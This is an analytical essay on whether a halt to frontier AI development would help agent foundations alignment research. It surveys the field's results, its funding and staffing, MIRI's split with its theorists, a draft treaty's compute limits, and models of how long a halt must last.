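Researchers have worked on agent foundations for about thirteen years, and most of the problems they listed near the start are still open. At the end of 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own included, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The extra time from a halt would fix only some of the possible causes. The field may have needed more years or more people, it may have had nothing real to study, or its basic concepts may be wrong.

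### The results since 2013

Logical induction, from 2016, is probably still the field's clearest success. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. An agent that considers only what its own choice causes will betray. Under functional decision theory both copies cooperate, because they run the same calculation and will get the same answer, and both do better than if they had betrayed each other. Applying the theory in general, though, requires working out what would follow if a fixed calculation gave a different answer, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Emmy needs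 the same method to reason about her five-dollar bill.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) represent a situation as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell is the world that results. The same worlds fit into many tables, so a theorist can compare different ways of separating the agent from its environment, such as treating a team as one agent or as several.

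His finite factored sets (2021) deal with cause and time. The standard methods, based largely on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, infer causes from statistics about variables that someone has already chosen. Garrabrant starts instead from a set of possible worlds and identifies each world by a combination of independent factors, much as two coordinates locate a point on a grid. One variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that determine the other. When two people each toss a coin, the first coin's result depends on one factor and whether the coins match depends on both, so the first coin's result comes before the match.

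Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its confidence over complete descriptions of the world and can go badly wrong if none of them is true. Kosoy and Appel allow partial hypotheses. One might be that every second digit in a sequence is zero, with the other digits left open. The agent then prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. The theory provides guarantees about how well such an agent will do, even though none of its hypotheses describes the whole world.

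More recent work is about concepts. Two minds may divide up the world differently, so a goal stated in one mind's terms may mean nothing in the other's. *Natural Latents* (2025), part of a research programme associated with John Wentworth, studies when they can translate. A latent variable is something that people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe. If a bent coin is tossed thousands of times and the tosses are divided into two long batches, the coin's bias accounts for everything the batches have in common, and anyone can estimate it closely from either batch alone. Roughly speaking, a latent with both properties is "natural", and the paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation.

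This bears on the problem of making more diamond. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains how they interact, natural latents over those parts will still make sense in the new theory. A goal defined in terms of those latents might survive the discovery that atoms are not fundamental. But the guarantee holds only in principle, since the two minds still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The paper presents its conditions as a first step.

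Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, has developed a related theory called condensation. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep answers in notebooks and label each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor arrives with several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant label, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population growth both use differential equations, so it is more efficient to put those in their own notebook than to copy them into two. The shared notebooks represent concepts. Ordinary data compression need not produce anything like them, because it only minimizes total length and the result may be unreadable.

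Eisenstat proved that two people who each organise the same material almost perfectly must produce nearly equivalent notebooks, so they can translate between them. This is surprising because, as *A summary of condensation* (2026) notes, the way a mind divides up the world often seems arbitrary. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), adds that a person can answer a typical question from a small part of the condensed information, without unpacking the rest.

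Demski is enthusiastic but finds large gaps in the theory. Some material cannot be condensed perfectly, or even approximately. The theory doesn't account for how long the clerks spend thinking. Its results also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching everything with a matching label, which he considers artificial.

The field has completed only part of its original agenda. Logical induction largely answered one of its questions, and natural latents and condensation are a start on the problem of keeping an agent's goal stable as it learns. But theorists still have no accepted account of how an embedded agent should weigh an option it knows it will not take, how it can trust a smarter successor, or how to make it indifferent to being switched off.

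### Too few years, or too few people

Thirteen years is not long for this kind of mathematics. Pascal and Fermat worked out the odds in games of chance in 1654, but probability had no generally accepted axioms until Andrei Kolmogorov published his in 1933. Agent foundations has also had less attention than the dates suggest, because it was MIRI's top research priority for only about four years, until the secret engineering programme began in 2017.

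Agent foundations researchers have mostly not solved the field's old problems, and have tended to open new lines of work instead. If the field had lacked only time, a halt would be the ideal remedy, but one would also expect steady progress on the old problems. Moving on to new work may be normal in a young field, or it may mean that nobody knows where to look for the answers.

The lack of people is easier to document. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about three full-time researchers work on Kosoy's programme, with one to ten on natural latents and related theories and one to ten on trust in successors. It puts the number of people trying to reverse-engineer neural networks at 100 to 200. These figures are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but that roughness can't explain so large a gap. If agent foundations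 had employed thirty people full-time for all thirteen years, which is almost certainly too generous, the total would be 390 researcher-years. The people reverse-engineering networks do that much work every two to four years.

Difficulty finding people who could do original work may have held the field back more than a lack of money. MIRI spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year on everything it did between 2019 and 2023, and it had reserves of $16 million at the end of 2024, so it could have paid for a few more theorists.

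A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update counted perhaps ten to twenty original attempts at alignment and thought this was far too few to support MIRI's pessimism, especially as many of the people behind them had similar backgrounds. The commenter also argued that conceptual advances tend to come suddenly, citing Einstein before 1905 and Darwin before *On the Origin of Species*. To most outsiders, each was just somebody "doing some weird thing over there" until he published work that made sense to everyone else. On this view, a decade with little visible progress is weak evidence about the next decade.

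That is true, but the examples are all famous successes, and nobody keeps a list of the weird projects that failed. The advances were also much less sudden for the people who made them. Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, and Einstein said he had been puzzling over light since he was sixteen. Both had plenty of evidence to work from.

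If agent foundations has been slow mainly because too few people work on it, donors or governments could train and hire hundreds of theorists without a halt in AI development. A halt would help only by giving donors and governments time to do this.

### Was the period before 2020 a pause?

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, attributes the slow progress to a lack of contact with real systems. She uses alignment research before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a guide to what it would be like during a pause. At that time, researchers proved theorems, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments, and she thinks very little came of it. Her examples are MIRI's research, Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which an AI learns what people want by helping them, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In her view, this work may even have done harm by spreading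 misleading ideas, such as the expectation that AI systems will rigidly maximise some fixed quantity.

Belrose's evidence against agent foundations is weaker than it looks. The failure MIRI admitted in 2020 was of its secret engineering programme, and Russell's work belongs to a different tradition. Logical induction and functional decision theory both date from the years she describes. Rafael Harth replied to her that the failure of one approach doesn't show that current approaches are better. If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, MIRI's research was always unlikely to succeed.

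In another reply under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a commenter said progress had been so limited largely because "only a very few people were working on it". Belrose answered that she did not literally expect researchers to go back to pure theory during a pause, but she did expect the quality of their work to fall considerably. One participant who sided with her would take one year of current progress over ten years of pre-2018 research.

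Another participant pointed out that someone can accept that judgement without accepting her prediction. Before 2020, researchers did not know what sort of system might lead to general AI, so they had little to guide their work. Most people in the field now expect it to come from deep learning. During a halt, researchers would still have that knowledge, along with models far stronger than any they had in 2019.

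Agent foundations does not seem to have sped up once theorists had language models to examine, which suggests that a lack of real systems was not what held them back. Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets all appeared within about a year of GPT-3, but none of them came from studying it. Natural latents and condensation followed in 2025, at much the same slow pace.

This is only weak evidence against Belrose's explanation, because most theorists made little use of the models. That may now be changing. Demski suggests treating the activity inside a neural network as the material to condense, and checking whether the resulting "notebooks" are concepts that people can understand. If the notebooks turned out to be gibberish, theorists would learn something they could not have learned from a proof. They could run this test on existing models, so a halt would not prevent it.

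### Were the concepts wrong?

The fourth explanation, that theorists have been asking the wrong questions, is the most worrying for supporters of a halt. If it is right, the same people would spend the extra years on the same questions. A halt would then help only if it lasted long enough for other researchers to replace them, or if the field deliberately recruited people who think differently.

Theorists have repeatedly found an elegant answer for a reasoner with nearly unlimited resources and then not known how to adapt it to a realistic one. Demski complains that condensation ignores the limits on computing power, "like so many other models of rationality". AIXI ignores them too, and the algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to use. Adapting these theories may just be hard, or the limits may be the most important fact about real minds, in which case a theory should include them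 from the start.

Theorists in this field have, however, been willing to abandon assumptions, unlike the physicists who held on to the ether. Garrabrant dropped the assumption of a fixed boundary around the agent with Cartesian frames, and the need for somebody to supply the variables with finite factored sets. Kosoy and Appel dropped the requirement that one hypothesis be exactly true.

Wentworth and Eisenstat also reached similar mathematics from different philosophies. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Yet Eisenstat's own theorem gives conditions under which there is a correct set of concepts, apart from how they are labelled. This agreement may mean that they have found something real, but it is weaker evidence because both come from the same small community.

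Nobody can tell from the results alone whether agent foundations has been slow because it has the wrong concepts or because it has too few people. A field of twenty people might look much the same whether or not its concepts were right. Hiring a few dozen theorists from other backgrounds would be a cheap way to find out, and it would not require a halt.

### Work that has to happen in order

More staff cannot speed up every kind of work. Suppose a project would take its present team 20 years, and half of the work consists of steps that each depend on the one before. The other half consists of separate tasks that people can do at the same time. With *n* times as many equally good staff, the project takes

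10 + 10/*n* years.

Twice the staff would finish in 15 years, ten times the staff in 11, and unlimited staff in 10. If superintelligence were eight years away, no amount of hiring alone would finish the project in time, but ten times the staff and a three-year halt would be just enough.

This is the strongest reason to want calendar time and not only money. Money can buy a larger *n*, but it can't shorten the ten years of work that has to happen in order, so theorists need superintelligence to arrive later.

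Soares uses a larger example to argue against alignment work that also speeds up AI. He imagines that alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years, and that 900 of them divide easily among many people. The other 100 form four strands that each take 25 years from start to finish. If superintelligence is 26 years away, a discovery that completed all the divisible work but brought superintelligence two years closer would be fatal, because it would leave only 24 years for the 25-year strands.

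He thinks many people can observe existing AI systems at once, but the work of finding the right concepts mostly can't be divided up. In his reading of the history of science, researchers often build a field around subtly wrong concepts. Their students then replace those concepts, having learned enough technique to see the difficulty while still young enough to look at it in a new way. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even finishing in 25 years would be quick.

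Electromagnetism shows how one discovery can depend on another. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces a current. James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's ideas into equations in the 1860s, and trying to make sense of those equations led Einstein to special relativity in 1905. A government that hired a thousand extra physicists in 1831 might have shortened some of these steps, but it could not have assigned half of them to relativity right away, because the equations that led to it did not exist yet.

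If the concepts of agent foundations are wrong, a long halt might still help by giving a new generation of researchers time to replace them. That would take much longer than supporters of a ten-year halt have in mind.

A weakness of the argument is that nobody knows how much of agent foundations has to happen in order. The example only assumes that half of it does. Finite factored sets grew out of Cartesian frames, but most of the other results do not depend on one another, and different people could have worked on them at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that research in general has more often been held back by a lack of researchers and other resources. The formula also shows why a small field should hire first. Doubling the staff saves five years, while going from ten times the staff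 to twenty saves only six months. Calendar time matters most once the field has enough people to do all the work that can be done in parallel.

AI researchers could speed up this work, though perhaps not in proportion to their numbers. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the team, they will not finish in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Extra computing power would let AI researchers run more experiments at once, but it would not make any single experiment shorter.

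Theorists have no experiments to wait for. The steps they must take in order are mostly thoughts, so an AI that thinks faster than a person could finish them sooner. But speed alone would not correct a wrong concept. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who argued with him about it for decades. He expects developers to eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams. At present, though, copies of one model share the same biases, and a field that may have the wrong concepts needs people with different biases.

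## What a halt would do to researchers, funding and permitted work

A halt would give alignment theorists more time, but they would also need colleagues, salaries and permission to work. MIRI parted ways with its theorists while it was campaigning for a halt.

### MIRI and its theorists part ways

In April 2024 MIRI wrote that it was still supporting several technical research programmes, although policy and communications now came first. In its *June 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. In the same issue, it described its campaign to shut down frontier AI development.

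MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and turned to other priorities. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

One reader objected that a pause is useful only if people use the extra time, and that even if the plan was to wait for gene-edited children, MIRI should want to give them as much earlier work as possible. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he thought it was good that the field existed. He divided possible projects by whether they were alignment work and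 whether they would be valuable with or without a pause, and said MIRI was open to all four combinations.

MIRI said it stopped supporting agent foundations research for lack of time. A halt would provide more time, so this research is an obvious candidate for alignment work that a halt would make valuable. But MIRI thought a halt unlikely, and might not have wanted to fund research that would matter only if one happened. Yudkowsky and Soares would also have doubts even with more time, since they would rather leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence.

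Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, because the theory might be critical if AI systems could soon help develop it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided not to publish the letter, because the theorists would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and choose their own problems. At that point the theorists had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

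### Looking for money

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to his team's closure, and then on applying for grants and jobs. He had not found funding, so he invited people to support him through monthly payments on Patreon. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level, then $50, to earn a salary. He added a $500 level, and somebody soon took it.

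The research continued after the split. Demski planned to keep working on how one intelligence can trust another, and he has since published his reviews of condensation. In 2026 he was also a mentor at a month-long seminar near Prague run by AFFINE, a small organisation that trains people to work on the theoretical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The seminar was free and had 30 places, but when applications opened AFFINE was still looking for money to pay participants a stipend.

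AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* put the seminar's cost at $179,520, or about $6,000 per place. With more money, AFFINE would have added a year of grants for the ten or so most promising participants. After the seminar, AFFINE was planning a second one for January and still hoped to start a longer fellowship.

There is plenty of money for reducing the danger from AI, but little of it reaches this kind of theory. Other alignment work attracts far more. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported more than $30 million in funding commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), enough to pay for over 160 of AFFINE's seminars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of FAR.AI's backers, expected to give $20–40 million in its 2026 rounds, according to an announcement reproduced by Granted AI.

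A few paid posts exist. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that an organisation called Resolution offered him one in agent foundations, then withdrew the offer because it feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. The field has so few employers that one such decision can matter a great deal to a theorist.

### What the draft treaty would restrict

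The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in 2025 would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Models that already existed when the treaty began could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

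The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group could run modest experiments in private but would struggle to train a banned model in secret.

Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level that would require permission.

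The treaty would also restrict research on training methods that would make general AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either "prohibited" or "controlled", which means it could continue under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop everyone in their territory from doing it.

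### Which alignment work would stay legal

The article on restricted research does not mention alignment, so researchers would have to work out what the general rules allow. The table applies those rules to the main kinds of alignment work.

| Work | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Proofs about agents, goals and beliefs | Allowed, unless they lead to a practical way of building general AI |
| Examining the inside of an existing model | Allowed, but large models would have to run in monitored facilities |
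| Correcting an existing model with under 10²² operations of training | Allowed without approval, if the method does not also make general AI much more capable |
| The same with 10²² to 10²³ operations | Needs approval, and may use only listed methods |
| The same with more than 10²³ operations | Banned without a special exemption |
| Training a model to run a business, to see whether it becomes deceptive | Probably controlled or prohibited, even on a small scale |
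| Training a new frontier model to test whether a remedy still works | Banned without a special exemption |

The numerical limits are less severe for experimenters than they look. Kutasov and colleagues used about 85 million tokens in the largest version of their lookalike training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Even a model with a trillion parameters would therefore need only about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, a twentieth of the amount that would require approval. But the weights of such a model would nearly fill the memory of 16 H100s, leaving too little for training, so the team would need a monitored facility.

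Larger experiments would be much harder to arrange. For each run, researchers would have to submit all their code and data, get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an official list. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research, yet a new way of aligning models is bound to be unfamiliar. Officials could add a new method to the list, or exempt "safety evaluations" and other work they considered safe from the limits, but either government could veto the decision.

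A method that makes a model behave better may also make it more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The treaty's text restricts only methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities, but the accompanying commentary refers to all research that might increase them. A cautious official could use the broader wording to stop much alignment work.

Agent foundations would have the fewest problems, because its theorists don't need chips. The danger for them is that their work could lead to a kind of AI that the halt restricts. Scher and colleagues would let officials extend the restrictions to other approaches to AI, including "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, which is built from explicit rules and logic. MIRI's own treaty would probably make its secret 2017 programme illegal, even though the programme aimed to produce an AI that people could align.

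A theorist could also make a restricted discovery by accident. The treaty would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. One model for this is the American law on nuclear secrets, under which information can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Such secrecy might hinder researchers. Demski came away "somewhat burned-out" from highly secretive work at MIRI and thought the secrecy had slowed research significantly, because secret research gets less feedback.

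A halt could also restrict research on human enhancement. The commentary lists connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, among the fields that governments might later restrict. Emulating a human brain would require such a map.

The draft's rules for using existing models may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the draft concentrates on training. They warned that monitoring how models are used would get harder as models improved. Models are now probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so inspectors would want to know what a team of automated researchers was working on. A theorist who asked a model for proofs about ideal agents might have to show that the answers would not help anyone build such an agent.

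National laws could be stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. In November 2026, *Reason* magazine wrote that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine argued that this would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, alignment researchers would need an explicit exemption to keep the models they study.

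### Where researchers and money would go

Supporters of a halt can hope it would move researchers from making AI more capable to making it safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. If 1% of them took up agent foundations, the field would gain about 50 people and probably more than double in size. Not all of them would be good at it, but they would bring habits of thought that the field lacks.

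The draft treaty would do little to move AI researchers into alignment. It suggests tracking where former AI researchers work, and takes as a model the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research. But under that model, researchers only need to do harmless work, which doesn't have to be alignment. The treaty encourages work on medical AI, robots and other specific applications, where many of them could find well-paid jobs without learning a new subject. None of the seven divisions planned for the treaty's technical body is for alignment, and the research that body would lead is on better ways to monitor chips.

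Some researchers might go abroad. A commenter on MIRI's newsletter predicted that if the United States shut down AI development, countries such as the United Arab Emirates would quietly recruit its researchers, and that many would accept if technical people had stopped taking MIRI seriously. This is a bigger problem for a national ban than for a treaty that nearly every country had joined, because under the treaty researchers would have fewer places to go and would find it hard to get enough chips there.

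Interest in alignment could also fade. Many people work on it or fund it because they think superintelligence may be only a few years away, and a successful halt would make the danger feel remote. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critique of the campaign to slow or stop AI development, doubts that doing so would by itself make anyone more careful. Grace thinks people are unlikely to forget a technology as valuable as AI, however long they have to wait. If she is right, companies would keep pressing to restart, and they would have a reason to fund alignment research if restarting depended on it.

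In genetic engineering, a halt led to safety work. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. At the Asilomar conference the following year, scientists agreed that some riskier work could resume if it used bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had suitable bacteria, so the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his team bred a strain, which American officials approved in 1976. But the biologists knew what they needed and could test whether they had it, while theorists in agent foundations often cannot say what a solution would look like.

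A later pause shows how such rules can hold up the wrong work. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. This also delayed attempts to develop mice that could catch MERS, which scientists wanted to use to test vaccines and treatments. Officials later exempted some of these projects, but the researchers had to wait. Alignment researchers who deliberately train a model to misbehave could easily face the same delay.

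A halt might lead donors to give more to slow theoretical work, even if overall interest in AI safety fell. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's account of giving $25,000 to an organisation that supports basic research, says such research might be critical if there is more time before AGI. The same reasoning could bring back funders who thought, as MIRI did, that agent foundations would not produce results soon enough.

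A halt might also leave donors poorer. Scher and colleagues accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and much of the money for AI safety comes from fortunes made in technology. But theorists need little funding. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund could give away only $10 million a year, half its lowest estimate for 2026, AFFINE's seminar would still take less than 2% of it. Whether theorists get paid depends much more on what donors think of the work than on how much money donors have.

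### Dividing effort before a halt

People worried about AI already have to choose between doing alignment research and campaigning for more time. Herd and cousin_it (2026) discussed this choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, exchanging statements in private and revising them until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points and ended with much closer views.

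The LessWrong user cousin_it thinks activism is undervalued and would move some money to it, because AI companies move faster than society can respond and campaigners don't need technical skills to change that. Ralph Nader, for example, made cars safer without working on car technology. Seth Herd thinks whether to move money depends on the project, and used simple mathematical models to compare projects. His priority is finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, since people now mostly guess.

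The exchange also covers the risk that some alignment work does harm by hiding signs of misalignment that would otherwise frighten people into slowing down. It suggests that, ideally, fewer than 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies and a larger share of the people making AI more capable would resign in public protest. If every worried researcher left, only the optimistic ones would remain at the companies.

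One reader of MIRI's newsletter wanted campaigners to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. Suppose 100 alignment researchers have four years before superintelligence arrives, and every 25 who campaign instead of doing research delay its arrival by two years. If nobody campaigns, they do 400 researcher-years of work. If 25 campaign, the other 75 have six years and do 450. If 50 campaign, the other 50 have eight years and do only 400.

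The example assumes that the campaign is certain to succeed and that the number of researchers stays the same afterwards. With 25 campaigners, 50 recruits from AI companies who worked through the two extra years would raise the total from 450 to 550 researcher-years. If instead a third of the 75 researchers stopped work for those two years because they had lost interest, funding or permission, the total would fall back to 400 and the campaign would have gained nothing.

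## How long a halt must last and how success would be recognised

A halt might have to last ten years, fifty years or indefinitely, depending on who works on the theory and whether they succeed. Governments would have to maintain the halt while computers improved and rivals looked for ways to cheat. Somebody would then have to decide whether the theory was good enough, without any safe way to test it on a superintelligence.

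### Five years or several decades

Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might make the world much safer than continuing the present race would, but might not be long enough. They want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades, because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is. Leaders could end a long halt early if the problem turned out to be easy. But leaders would probably also want years to deal with dangers that a theory of alignment would not remove, such as mass unemployment and the use of AI to concentrate power.

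The draft treaty might not last that long. A country could refuse to join, or a member could work on superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between risking a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves. Their draft lets countries keep their existing chips under inspection, so a country that broke the treaty openly could resume development quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose much of the AI they already use.

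### How the limits would wear away

If methods kept improving threefold a year, the treaty's fixed limit on training would allow 243 times as much effective computation after five years as when the treaty began, and about 59,000 times as much after ten. The limit on unmonitored chips would also weaken, because after two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 could do at the start. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor them even if they could.

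The treaty's restrictions on research would therefore have to stop almost all progress in methods. Methods could improve by no more than 8% a year if the erosion is to stay below a factor of ten over thirty years. One big discovery could use up most of that allowance. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues quote. Inspectors would have some warning if the erosion were steady, but they might have none before a discovery like that.

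Hardware would also improve during a halt. In 2023 Belrose assumed that the computing power a given amount of money buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. AI systems would then run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments lifted the halt all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. Hardware or methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends are called an overhang. Belrose thinks nearly all the danger from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because researchers would have no experience with anything close to the new system.

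Belrose was criticising proposals that did not restrict hardware research, whereas MIRI's draft would restrict research on better AI chips. Governments that already monitored the chips could also raise the training limit in small steps. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, and points out that even a gradual restart would give developers better hardware faster than they would otherwise have got it. But her 16-fold gain from hardware is much smaller than the 59,000-fold gain that better methods could bring over the same ten years, so the size of the overhang would depend mostly on whether the research restrictions worked.

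A faster restart might not be more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a year's pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. In Gan's scenario, an early pause of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because developers restart with more computing power and so spend less time at each dangerous level of capability. Gan assumes that the danger of moving from one level to the next does not depend on speed. If Belrose is right that fast progress is itself dangerous, the extra computing power could do more harm than good.

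### Why an agreement gets harder to police

Growing computing power could also weaken an agreement before anyone broke it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries agree to freeze their AI capabilities for three years while continuing safety research. The country that is six months behind could secretly resume development and try to catch up before the leader responded.

A follower that began cheating at the start of the halt would need 12 months to catch up. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their computing power every six months, so a follower that began cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The gap between the frozen models would not have changed in those two years, but inspectors would have less than half as long to notice the cheating.

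Gan gives each outcome a value to work out how likely inspectors must be to catch cheating. A country gets 2.5 if both sides keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating early enough, both sides race and the cheater gets 1. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it works and loses it 1.5 if it fails, so a country has no reason to cheat if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time.

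Both countries have to pay for the inspections, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 pays for a 32% chance of detection only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. Halving the price of inspections would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the price would rule out an agreement from the start. Giving the follower as much computing power as the leader would also rule out an agreement, since the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

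Gan chose these values for illustration rather than estimating them from evidence. With the scenario's much higher risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than join in, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The follower's success might not matter much either, because in Gan's calculations a leader that waited the full three years would fall behind for a time but still be the first to build AI that surpasses top experts.

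For these reasons, the model does not reliably predict how many months a real treaty would last. It is more useful for showing that a treaty gets harder to police as the supply of chips grows, even if everyone obeys it. If neither country's computing power grew, the catch-up time would stay the same. MIRI's draft would track new chips but not forbid countries from making them, so a halt meant to last decades might also need a limit on production.

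### When safety research yields little

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines two promises a government might make: a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a deadline that prevents safety measures from delaying development long enough for a rival to catch up. Gan takes the main figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The ceiling is about 5% a month for all the leading companies together, and the longest acceptable delay is a year.

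Safety research in this model builds up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous by the same proportion. Let *w* be the monthly danger from a system when a pause begins, and let *m* be the rate at which research reduces it. After *v* months of pause, the danger is

*w* · e^(−*mv*).

Bringing it down to a ceiling *c* therefore takes

*v* = ln(*w*/*c*) / *m* months.

Gan requires systems already in use to meet the ceiling before a pause starts, so the calculation matters mostly for the stronger systems developers want to build afterwards. Without any new safety knowledge, the strongest system in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, *m* would be about 0.24, and building up the necessary knowledge would take 17.2 months.

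But that value of *m* is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the research were a tenth as productive, the same reduction would take 14 years, and if it were a hundredth as productive, 143 years. As *m* approaches zero, *v* grows without limit. If *m* is zero, the research is at an impasse, and no halt is long enough because more years of the same research would not produce a solution.

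A government could not safely make both promises without some evidence that *m* is large enough. In Gan's scenario, a company cannot keep both under any plan if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. At 69% or more, it could keep both by doing only safety research for a year, then resuming development while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 69%, this would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

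The model also assumes that knowledge gained from early systems protects people just as well from later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as AI improved, a year of learning beforehand would not be enough, even at the assumed productivity. A finished theory of agents would be unusually valuable here because theorists want results that hold however capable the agent becomes.

The model assumes that research makes AI a little safer every month, which fits agent foundations badly. An unfinished theory of how goals stay stable might not make any system safer. The monthly gain, *m*, could look like zero for twenty years, whether theorists were close to an answer or had no chance of finding one.

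### True solutions and false ones

This illustration is original, with numbers invented for simplicity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary researchers can solve alignment. If they can, they find and accept a true solution at a rate of 5% a year. Whether or not they can, they also accept a false solution at a rate of 5% a year. Governments end the halt as soon as the researchers accept any solution.

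| Length of halt | True solution accepted | False solution accepted | Still halted | True solution, if nobody ever accepts a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16% | 35% | 49% | 20% |
| 20 years | 22% | 53% | 25% | 32% |
| 40 years | 25% | 68% | 8% | 43% |

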